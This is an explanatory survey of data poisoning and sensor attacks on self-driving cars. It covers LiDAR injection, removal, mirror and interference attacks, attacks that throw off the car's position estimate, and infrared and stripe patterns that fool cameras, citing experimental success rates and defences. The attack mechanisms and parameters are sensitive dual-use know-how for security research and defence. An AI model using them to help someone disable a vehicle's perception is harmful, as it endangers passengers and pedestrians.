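# Data poisoning and sensor manipulation attacks on self-driving vehicles that process data at the edge

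## How does a self-driving car turn sensor data into driving, and what is processed at the edge?

In a data poisoning attack on a self-driving vehicle, an attacker alters the examples from which a driving model learns, so that the finished model misbehaves. In a sensor manipulation attack, the attacker interferes with what the vehicle's cameras, laser scanners, radars or positioning receivers measure on the road. Either way, the vehicle acts on false information within fractions of a second, often with nobody behind the wheel to notice that the scene looks wrong. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had 3,000 self-driving vehicles in February 2026 and provided more than 400,000 public rides a week.

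### From measurement to movement

Driving software has to work out, many times a second, where the car is and what surrounds it. Software can read signs and traffic lights in camera images, but glare, darkness and bad weather degrade the images. LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and each scan produces a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud. Heavy rain, fog and snow make LiDAR less effective. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed and works well in bad weather, but it captures shapes in little detail. Satellite positioning (GPS and similar systems) locates the car on the map but is unreliable between tall buildings and in underground car parks. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which software uses to keep estimating the car's position during short gaps in the satellite signal.

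Companies use different combinations of these sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight to eleven exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, and 12 cameras, eight LiDARs and six radars for the RT6, a robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres. An attack on LiDAR that works against one of these cars may not affect another, because not all of them have LiDAR.

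Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as a car approaches at 60 km/h. The car's sensors produce an image, a point cloud and a set of radar returns. Detection software, typically a neural network, marks the region that contains a person and adds a label, a position and a confidence score. Meanwhile, localisation software works out where the car is within its lane, usually by matching measurements to a detailed map of lanes, lights and road rules. Tracking software links the new detection to those in earlier frames and calculates the pedestrian's speed and direction. Prediction software then projects that motion over the next few seconds, and the projected path crosses the car's lane.

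The car then plans its response. *Autonomous Driving Security* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides planning into three layers. Mission planning selects the route through the road network, behaviour planning selects the manoeuvre (here, to stop), and motion planning works out the exact series of actions. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with new measurements.

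False measurements pass through the same chain and change along the way. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and mapped how errors in one module cause errors in the next. Tracking can filter out a brief false detection, but it can also fill in the frames where an attack fails, so that a flickering phantom object appears steady. Prediction can turn a phantom vehicle at medium range into a forecast collision close by, which makes the planner brake hard. The review's main warning is therefore that fooling one component does not necessarily endanger the car.

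### One network in place of several

An end-to-end driving model replaces several of these modules with a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into a path or driving commands. The British company Wayve trained one network for the entire driving task, and Tesla has moved toward this approach, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The newest type, the vision-language-action model, combines perception, prediction and planning in one large model that generates its output piece by piece, as a chatbot does.

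Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a middle course, in which engineers train the large components together but the system still produces explicit objects and road layouts. A separate on-board layer checks every path that the main model proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the security argument does not depend on his word. A checking program can compare a list of detected objects with other evidence, and a network that goes straight from pixels to steering need not produce such a list.

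The shift also limits how far older attack research applies. Zhang and colleagues left end-to-end driving and foundation-model systems out of their review, so their account of how errors spread holds for the modular design but may not hold for those systems.

Large driving models are slower than compact ones. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed publicly available driving models on one type of graphics processor. Compact networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while vision-language-action models and world models (networks that also learn how a scene will develop) took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control, so Waymo uses a fast network for the immediate driving and a vision-language model to supply hints about unusual scenes.

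### Three places of computation

Edge processing means computing near where the data is produced instead of in a distant data centre. The nearest place is the vehicle's own computer, which runs the whole cycle from sensing to control. The next nearest is a roadside unit (a fixed station that exchanges data with passing vehicles and may have its own sensors and server) or another nearby server. Studies use the word "edge" differently. *Waving the Double-Edged Sword* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies it only to the roadside tier and treats the vehicle as a separate layer, so an "edge attack" in that sense does not target the car's own computer.

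Roadside units can extend a car's view by sharing detections from their own sensors, a practice called cooperative perception. They can also take over some of the car's computing. *Latency-Aware Digital Twin-Assisted Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulates a roadside server that performs 25 trillion operations per second and cars that perform 2 trillion each. The simulation assumes cars with modest computers. Gupta and Passerone report that Baidu's RT6 robotaxi can perform up to 1,200 trillion operations per second. Such figures often count different kinds of arithmetic, but a car with that much computing power has little need for the simulated server.

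Companies train the models in data centres. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour on board. Training continues after release. Software flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings, engineers' tools generate better alternatives as new training data, and the company tests the retrained model in simulation before sending it to the cars. Some researchers propose federated learning, which does part of the training on the vehicles and combines only the resulting updates.

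### The deadline in metres

At 60 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 100 milliseconds and 50 metres in 3 seconds. If it brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 20 metres, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage.

*Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) uses a limit of 100 milliseconds for the full loop from sensor to actuator when the car needs immediate control. The limit rises to 300 milliseconds for more deliberate decisions, provided the car has a faster onboard system to fall back on.

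| Delay | Where it arises | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 63–85 ms | Compact driving networks, one plan (Huang and colleagues) | 1.1–1.4 m |
| 100 ms | Limit for immediate control (Parsa and colleagues) | 1.7 m |
| 150 ms | Median one-way link to Waymo's US remote staff (Waymo) | 2.5 m |
| 300 ms | Limit for deliberate decisions (Parsa and colleagues) | 5 m |
| 0.49–4.1 s | Large driving models, one plan (Huang and colleagues) | 8–68 m |

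Urgent decisions stay in the car because sending data to a server and waiting for a reply takes time. Parsa and colleagues model a car that does the early image processing itself and sends the result over the mobile network to a shared server. Sensing, on-board processing and the final command to the brakes take up to 16 milliseconds. Radio transmission, the fibre link, the wait for a free processor and the reply take up to about 21 more at the upper ends of the typical ranges. That leaves about 63 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond limit for the driving model to run. A compact end-to-end network takes about one millisecond on a 2025 data-centre processor, which fits easily. A vision-language-action model takes about 145, which exceeds the limit even without network delay.

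The remaining delay is the wait for a turn to transmit, which can grow from almost nothing to more than 50 milliseconds when many vehicles share a cell. Raw sensor data from one car also need around 100 megabits per second, while a 5G user can typically send 10 to 50. These figures are calculated for New York City, not measured on the road, but they correctly show that a link can be adequate on average and still be inadequate when the cell is crowded. An attacker who can jam or congest the link can create the same conditions. Liu and colleagues therefore make each vehicle responsible for avoiding collisions even when the roadside tier is unavailable.

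In Huang and colleagues' simulations, outdated commands caused more collisions than outdated camera images. The car repeated its last command whenever a new plan missed the deadline. With a 500-millisecond limit, one leading model collided on 80 to 90 percent of routes. When the researchers instead froze the camera image for bursts of up to 3 seconds but let the model keep planning with fresh speed and position data, collisions stayed near their normal rate.

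The team also drove a real vehicle at up to 4 metres per second on a 143-metre route. Its controller worked in 10-millisecond steps and followed plans that had to arrive within 1.2 seconds. Three models that met this limit finished 14 of 15 trips, and two that missed it finished none of 10. One of those two missed it by 4 milliseconds, too little to explain its failures, so the test supports the importance of the deadline but does not separate its effect from other causes. A car travelling at 60 km/h would cover 20 metres in 1.2 seconds.

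*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that even if each module meets its own deadline, the total delay still needs a bound, and a camera image and a LiDAR scan may describe different instants. If they are captured 50 milliseconds apart, a car at 60 km/h moves about 0.8 metres in between. A program that compares the two sensors to catch a false signal therefore has to tolerate differences of this size even when there is no attack.

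Remote human help is slower still. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car's software, which can reject their advice, but they do not steer. Average one-way delays across the industry range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, for which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected answers from seven companies in 2026. Several of the companies said that a car that loses its connection when it needs help enters a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over.

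### Before the drive or during it

Poisoning happens before deployment, while a company collects data, labels it or trains a model on it. The attacker can be far away by the time the model drives, and the flaw reaches every car that receives the model. If the attacker has planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour activated by a particular input pattern (the trigger), somebody must still present the trigger on the road. Sensor manipulation happens during the drive, requires a signal or object within reach of the sensor, and generally ends when the attacker stops or the car moves on.

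Continual retraining blurs this distinction. If recordings from the road become training data, someone who stages a scene in front of many cars could in principle affect both the current drive and a later model. This is an inference from how the retraining loop works, not a documented attack.

### What attackers know, reach and want

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows its internals, such as a network's parameters or a radar's waveform. A grey-box attacker has part of this information, and a black-box attacker can use only what is observable from outside. A white-box result shows that a weakness exists but gives less information about who could exploit it.

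Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access to the car's surroundings or exposed sensors, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, models or software. They rate the camera as the easiest of the main sensors to attack, since a printed pattern in its line of sight may be enough. They rate LiDAR and radar as harder because the attacker must produce a well-timed laser or radio signal. Poisoning usually does not require the attacker to be on the road, but it does require some access to the training data.

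Besides crashes, the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' review lead to sudden braking, stalled cars, unwanted lane changes, wrong routes and traffic violations, and an attacker may aim for any of these. Some are easier to cause than a collision because the car's caution helps produce them.

An outage in Wuhan, China, illustrates the effects of stopping a fleet. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. Cars blocked roads, some passengers got out amid traffic and others were stranded on an expressway, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. Police blamed a system failure, not an attack, and the cars had apparently made safety stops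 as designed. An attacker trying to cause a similar outage would have to reach something that all the cars share, such as a model or a network service, because a false signal at one junction would stop only the cars that pass it.

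## How can a LiDAR be made to see or miss an object?

A LiDAR converts the delay of each laser echo into a distance:

range = speed of light × travel time / 2

The division by two accounts for the light's trip out and back. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so a timing error of that size moves a point by 15 metres. The sensor places the point in the direction it was aiming when it fired. A basic LiDAR cannot tell where the light it detects came from, so it can mistake another laser of the right wavelength for an echo.

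### False echoes and lost echoes

In an injection attack, the attacker sends a pulse that reaches the sensor when an echo from a real object would. If the LiDAR fires towards an empty road and a strong pulse arrives 133 nanoseconds later, the point cloud gains a point 20 metres ahead. A single point is not enough to trigger a detection. To form the outline of a car, the attacker has to inject points in many neighbouring directions, which requires knowing the sensor's firing pattern and its current place in that pattern. Replaying a recorded pulse is simpler, but it adds delay, so the false object cannot appear closer than the attacker.

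An attacker can use the same precise timing to hide an object, by shifting its points far into the distance or so close to the sensor that they fall below its minimum range. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this physically in *You Can't See Me* (2023), at 5 km/h and from up to 10 metres away.

High-frequency removal does not require the attacker to synchronise with the LiDAR. The attacker fires pulses at the receiver at a much higher rate than the LiDAR emits its own, so false returns overwhelm the true echo in nearly every measurement. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), this completely randomises the affected points. A pedestrian still reflects the laser light, but the points that should outline the person are scattered at random distances, so the detector finds no person-shaped cluster.

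Early attacks were weak, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported a stable maximum of 200 false points on a common LiDAR. By 2023, a method called PLA-LiDAR had reached 4,200. These results are now out of date because they came from older sensors and slow or stationary targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found no earlier physical test above 5 km/h, beyond 15 metres, or on a vehicle controlled by driving software.

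### What newer LiDARs added

Many newer LiDARs have random pulse timing, pulse fingerprinting or both. Manufacturers introduced them to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, but these features also make some attacks harder.

Random pulse timing prevents an attacker who has recorded earlier pulses from predicting when the next one will fire. If the firing time varies by 100 nanoseconds, the forged points spread over 15 metres in depth and no longer form a wall. This blocks both synchronised injection and synchronised removal. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, also concludes that features like this make it harder to inject a chosen shape. Flooding still works because it does not depend on timing. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), by several of the same researchers as the 2025 study, showed this and reports hiding five cars from a detector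 with high-frequency removal.

Pulse fingerprinting checks whether an echo belongs to the LiDAR that receives it. Sato and colleagues measured two commercial models that send a pair of pulses for each distance measurement, with a gap that changes from pair to pair. The LiDAR apparently accepts an echo only if the gap matches. A flood of pulses gets through only when two of them happen to have the right spacing, and the researchers estimate the ideal chance of this as

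min(1, timing tolerance / interval between attack pulses)

If the spacing between attack pulses is ten times the tolerance, the pulses get through in about one measurement in ten. The 2024 attack succeeded against fingerprinting only 2.1 percent of the time.

Firing faster raises the chance of a match, but it also overheats the laser and weakens its pulses, so they no longer overpower the real echo. Sato and colleagues avoided this by flooding only while the LiDAR scanned the object they wanted to hide, which gave their laser time to cool. This adaptive attack is grey-box because the attacker must know roughly where the LiDAR is scanning. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted LiDARs, it removed 96 and 100 percent of the points in a 20-degree sector, where ordinary flooding removed at most 20 percent. In a 60-degree sector, it removed 38 and 90 percent.

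A longer and less predictable code would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits how much laser power a LiDAR can emit. Twice as many pulses at full strength double the average power. If the manufacturer instead halves the energy of each pulse, the LiDAR loses range that a fast car needs to brake in time. The power that returns from a small target falls with the fourth power of distance, so half the energy means about 16 percent less range. For a broad surface such as a wall, the returning power falls with the square of distance, so the loss is about 29 percent.

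*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype that marks its pulses by strength as well as timing. It measures distances of up to 120 metres and protects 73 percent of the point cloud under attack. This partial protection could be enough if the surviving points are spread evenly over objects, because in Sato and colleagues' road tests an attacker apparently had to remove at least 95 percent of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

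### Tests at road speed

Sato and colleagues tested their attacks on a private road against a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. Their device stood two metres from the lane and tracked the car automatically from 110 metres away, guided by the LiDAR's own infrared light. Aiming has to be precise, since an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. A pedestrian stood 10 metres in front of the device, also two metres from the lane. A person drove the car, and the researchers ran detection software on its LiDAR data.

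The table gives the results at 60 km/h. Attack success means the detector failed to report the pedestrian. The Livox Horizon faced ordinary high-frequency removal, and the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, faced the adaptive version.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
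| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

Removal succeeded against the Horizon at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, so a car that first detects the pedestrian there has no room left to react.

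The AT128 results are harder to interpret. The attack's success rate fell to 50 percent at 20 to 30 metres, mainly because the attack device sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time at that distance, so the 50 percent success rate is weak evidence that the attack had any effect there. The results beyond 50 metres are much clearer because the detector was reliable at that range until the attack began.

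The team tested injection on an older LiDAR with a fixed firing pattern. At 60 km/h, the attack placed about 1,000 points on average in a false wall 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car. A false wall that lasts only a few scans may cause hard braking, whereas an object has to stay hidden for many scans to cause a collision.

The full-system test used a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program, and carrying the same older type of LiDAR. Normally the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. When it was travelling at 5 km/h under a removal attack, it drove into the inflatable. In the injection test, it stopped from 15 km/h for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

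The researchers consider similar crashes very likely at higher speeds. They base this on two separate experiments, one with a fast car driven by a human and one with a slow self-driving vehicle. The device aims only from side to side, so it needs a flat, straight road and a known LiDAR height, and it tracks only one LiDAR. Detection relied on LiDAR alone, so cameras and radar could not reveal the pedestrian. However, researchers have also designed objects that fool LiDAR and cameras at the same time.

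Flooding leaves a distinctive pattern of random points, which Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise fairly easily. The car could then slow down. Recovering the hidden scene is harder because the affected points contain almost no information about it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* therefore proposes using the full waveform, the receiver's record of incoming light before the LiDAR reduces it to points.

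### Mirrors and wet roads

A mirror attack needs no laser, because the mirror redirects the car's own pulses. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a wall and returns the same way, the LiDAR calculates the wall's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. It therefore places a point behind the mirror, at a distance from the sensor equal to the sensor-to-mirror distance plus the mirror-to-wall distance. If the mirror deflects the pulse towards the ground or the sky instead, the object behind the mirror disappears from the point cloud. Random timing and fingerprinting should not prevent this attack, since the returning light is the LiDAR's own.

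Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested mirror attacks on an electric car running Autoware. Two mirror tiles made the software detect an "unknown" object. With four tiles, it classified the object as a car with 65 percent confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74 percent. When the software drove at 8 km/h, every successful attack made the car stop. The angle of the mirrors determined how early the phantom object appeared, and at the shallowest angle the car braked abruptly with only a few metres to spare.

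In the team's simulation, the car braked from 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the vehicle behind hit it. That vehicle used a basic rule for keeping its distance, so the simulation shows how a collision could happen but doesn't measure how likely one is.

The removal test was more limited. The researchers put a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone four metres ahead, and the software marked the cone's position as free space. Hiding a whole vehicle this way would take a much larger mirror, which would itself be an obstacle visible to the cameras.

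A thermal camera can expose both attacks. In the team's images, the phantom car had no heat signature and the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt. But hot weather reduces this contrast, and thermal cameras often lack the resolution to detect a small or distant mirror. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a software-only defence that deletes the phantom points. It reduced the number of scans in which Autoware's tracker kept the phantom in the car's path from 41 of 85 to one. No closed-loop drive with the defence ended in a phantom stop or a rear-end collision, though these drives used a single reference attack.

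Rain creates some of the same problems without an attacker, because a wet road reflects pulses away from the sensor much as a mirror does. Rain also weakens the LiDAR's pulse more than an attacker's beam, because the pulse crosses the rain twice and the beam crosses it once. If rain removes 20 percent of the light over 50 metres, an echo from that distance loses 36 percent and an attack beam loses 20 percent. Rain could therefore make it easier to overpower the real echo, although scattered light would also make the attack beam harder to aim. Yahia and colleagues tested mirror attacks on dry pavement, so their results don't show how well these attacks work in rain.

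### Interference with the electronics

Electromagnetic interference bypasses the optics. Wires and circuit tracks inside a LiDAR act as unintended antennas, so a radio signal can disturb the receiver or the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition. In tests on five commercial LiDARs, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (*PhantomLiDAR*, 2024) distorted distances, removed points, injected points and switched a LiDAR off.

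Distortion was the least harmful effect, shifting points by up to 10 centimetres. In simulations of this error, five detectors kept more than 92 percent of their normal accuracy. Injection had a much stronger effect, adding more than 16,000 false points in a ring around one LiDAR. Earlier laser attacks on the same LiDAR model had added about 3,000, because a laser affects only the part of the scan that faces it.

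The attacker can switch the LiDAR off by exploiting a safety feature. The interference falsifies readings from the part that monitors the motor, and the LiDAR shuts down to protect itself and people nearby. It stays off until somebody restarts it by hand, so the effect outlasts the attack. But the attacker has to bring the antenna within 30 to 50 centimetres, which is feasible at a red light but not in moving traffic.

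Hiding objects worked from further away. In tests below 10 km/h, the researchers followed a car closely and tried to hide their own vehicle from that car's detector, which missed it in 436 of 500 scans (87.2 percent). From the roadside, as the target car turned, the attack succeeded in 167 of 200 scans (83.5 percent). The range was about four metres, much shorter than a laser's, but the antenna needed little aiming and could point 35 degrees to the side. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving vehicle. They recommend better shielding and filtering, and suggest stricter interference standards because the LiDARs on sale have passed the existing tests.

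### Losing the car's position

Many self-driving systems also use LiDAR for localisation. A method called scan matching rotates and shifts the newest point cloud until it lines up with the previous one or with a stored map. In simplified form, it looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the matching point in the reference. The result depends on the shape of the surroundings. Two long, smooth walls fix a car's sideways position firmly but reveal almost nothing about how far along the road it has travelled. A few poles or corners may supply that information, and an attacker who alters them can shift the estimated position while leaving most of the scan intact.

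*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score that identifies such weak spots along a route. In simulation, removal attacks at the places the team selected caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres at random locations. The team then attacked a real ground robot, testing three positioning programs. Removal caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and injection caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. A car on a local road needs to drift only 0.29 metres to touch the lane line. However, the robot relied only on LiDAR, whose range the team had limited to 50 metres, so a car with satellite positioning and motion sensors may be harder to mislead.

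The attack in *SLAMSpoof* works best in open areas with few landmarks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended it to city streets and building interiors. The false wall moves between scans, but by little enough that the software still accepts the match, and the small errors accumulate. In simulation, this produced a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for a stationary wall. Two of the three positioning programs tested already combined LiDAR with inertial sensors, so that combination is not a sufficient defence.

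An indoor test with a real laser reached nearly 100 percent. Each figure comes from 100 software runs on recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks. The method also requires knowing the LiDAR's scan pattern, and the researchers expect it to work less well against LiDARs with random timing or fingerprinting.

Their defence keeps the inertial estimate separate and uses it as a check. The software compares the direction and speed from scan matching with those from motion sensors and wheel measurements, which do not depend on laser light. If the two disagree too much, it discards the LiDAR position, continues on inertial data and restarts scan matching after the attack. In simulation, 96 percent of its alarms were correct and it caught 97 percent of the attack-induced errors. It works with standard sensors, whereas defences that analyse the raw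 waveform need data that most commercial LiDARs do not make available. However, inertial estimates drift, so the vehicle can rely on them only for a limited time, and the researchers found it difficult to tune the detector for an unknown route.

Attackers can also hide landmarks without a laser. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered selected roadside objects with material that absorbs near-infrared light, which made three neural networks less accurate at aligning point clouds. The attacker needs a copy of the car's localisation model to choose the objects, and access to the roadside to cover them before the car arrives.

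### How current detectors compare

Most attack studies used detectors that are now several years old. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested a more varied set of nine models, published between 2021 and 2026, on recordings from 195 drives in Waymo's public dataset. It simulated both injection and removal, using results from physical experiments to set the strength of each attack. An injection succeeded if the detector reported a box that overlapped the phantom vehicle by at least 70 percent, and a removal succeeded if no reported box overlapped the real vehicle by that much.

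More accurate detectors missed fewer targets when the attack left some points in place. When it deleted about 90 percent of the points in a wide sector, the most accurate model missed the target half the time and the least accurate missed it 77 percent of the time. When a narrower attack deleted every point in its sector, all nine models missed at least 94 percent of targets. These rates cover only scans in which the simulated attack fired, so they exclude the aiming and timing failures that Sato and colleagues encountered on the road.

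The pattern reversed with injection. In the hardest test with a stationary phantom, success rates ranged from 32 percent against the least accurate detector to 54 percent against one of the most accurate. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove the problem, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of their phantom detections a confidence above 70 percent.

The researchers suspect that a common training method teaches detectors to accept the kind of isolated vehicle that an injection attack produces. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the points of real vehicles from one scene and paste them into another, sometimes in places where a real LiDAR could not have recorded them. This is not data poisoning, because developers do it deliberately to improve accuracy. The evidence that it makes detectors vulnerable is indirect and comes partly from an experiment in which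 the team added a memory of the recent scene to one detector. The change slightly improved the detector's resistance to removal attacks but made it more vulnerable in five of the six injection tests.

Detectors that combine several scans also relied heavily on the newest one. In one removal test, a model that uses four scans missed the target about 47 percent of the time after a single attacked scan and about 90 percent after four. Once a clean scan arrived, the miss rate dropped to about 15 percent, even though the other three scans were still corrupted. This reliance helps the detector recover quickly after an attack, but a few false scans can also have an immediate effect.

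ATLAS has not yet been checked against physical attack equipment. The only defence it evaluates is the team's own memory module, so it does not rank published defences such as MirrorGuard.

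## How can cameras be deceived?

A camera only measures incoming light. Unlike a LiDAR, it sends out no pulses whose reflections it could recognise. Light passes through a protective cover and a lens, and a sensor collects it for a set time. A processor then turns the readings into an image, which software uses to find objects or estimate distances. An attacker can change the scene in front of the camera or interfere with one of these steps.

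The method of attack affects who is at risk. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an altered scene can deceive any car that passes, while a damaged lens affects one car wherever it goes. Light aimed at a camera works only while the attacker keeps it on target.

### Signs and patches

Early attacks changed the appearance of real objects. Gupta and Passerone describe ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack in which patterned stop signs caused a detector to classify them as other objects. In 2020, researchers used projectors and electronic displays to create phantom pedestrians, vehicles and speed limits, which could make a car brake hard or drive too fast. The detectors in those experiments are out of date, but attackers still design physical patterns in much the same way.

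A pattern that fools a network in one photograph often fails when the camera moves, because its size, angle and colours change. A method called expectation over transformation deals with this by searching for a pattern that works on average across many simulated views. In simplified form, it looks for the pattern p that minimises

E[ L( f( t(x + p) ) ) ]

where x is an image of the object, t is a random change of view, f is the network and E is the average over all the changes. The loss L measures how far the network is from giving the answer the attacker wants. To turn a stop sign into a speed limit, L can be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the chosen speed limit. The attack succeeds when this difference falls below zero.

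In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) applied the method to traffic signs. They simulated perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, rotations of up to 6 degrees, lightness changes of up to 20 percent, motion blur, and signs as small as 18 pixels across. Wider ranges would cover more situations but make a working pattern harder to find. The attack is black-box because the search needed only the network's confidence scores, but the attacker still needs some way to obtain them.

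The attack formed the pattern with near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors record. A filter would block it, but carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money, weakens night vision and makes lane markings harder to detect. The light mainly raises the red values in the image, so the lit and unlit parts of the sign form a pattern.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded on simulated images of European-style signs under different ambient light. Success means the network misread the sign as the one the attacker chose or, in the last column, found no sign.

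| Light on the sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96% | 76% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 92% | 69% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 81% | 57% | 99% |
| 4,000 lux | 41% | 15% | 95% |
| 5,000 lux | 5% | 1% | 85% |

Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so the attack looks most practical at dusk, at night or in deep shade. Hiding a sign was also much easier than the targeted attack, which makes the car misread it as a specific other sign. A car that doesn't see a stop sign may drive through the junction just as it would after misreading one, although Zimmer and colleagues consider the targeted attack more dangerous.

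In physical tests, success rates reached 100 percent under some conditions, and the attack also worked on a camera in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The researchers assumed a camera without an infrared filter and a car that relies on vision alone. A map that lists the stop sign would give the car a second source of information. Commercial sign recognition, covered in a later section, is also harder to attack than a research network.

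Their defence looks for infrared patterns within the outline of a sign. Its F1-score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was as high as 99 percent. However, the team designed it for infrared attacks on traffic signs, so it does not address printed patches or attacks on other objects.

Other attacks are hard for people to notice because they depend on timing or viewpoint. Many cameras read out an image row by row. GhostStripe, an attack that Gupta and Passerone describe, exploits this by using rapidly changing LED light to put coloured stripes across a sign in the image, while people see steady light. Retroreflective patches are inconspicuous by day and change a sign's appearance only when headlights hit them. In a simpler experiment, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h.

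*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which look distorted except from a particular viewpoint. The attack takes effect 6 to 10 metres from the target, a distance that a car at 60 km/h covers in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The car therefore has little time to react, but the attack can affect only a few frames. Attackers can also optimise images to slow down processing, as a later section explains.

### Stripes and stereo depth

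A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two views:

distance = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the spacing between the lenses. The disparity d is the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images. Software finds d by comparing a small area of one image with possible matches in the other and picking the closest.

Repeating patterns interfere with this matching step. A stripe looks like its neighbour, so several positions match about equally well. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

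C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch at pixel x, s is the width of one repeat in pixels and n is any whole number. Suppose f × B equals 84, so that an object 7 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 6 pixels, disparities of 6 and 18 also fit. The software could then place the object at 14 metres or at 4.7 metres.

A repeating pattern alone does not always deceive a stereo depth network. When *DepthVanish* tested a small patch with a plain repeating pattern 7 metres away, the network estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. Attackers can instead optimise each pixel of the patch, but *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that such patches transfer poorly from one stereo network to another.

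Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, gained finer control with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They trace the weakness to how a camera's pixels sample the pattern and how its two lenses are calibrated. Both can create slight differences between the images, which presumably affect which of several near-equal matches the system selects. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. It also affected a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

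The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The software judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The team also demonstrated the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h, but only in simulation.

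The opposite error could be more dangerous, because a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 20 metres may start braking too late. The road test demonstrated false braking, so it doesn't show how a complete car would respond to an obstacle that seems too far away.

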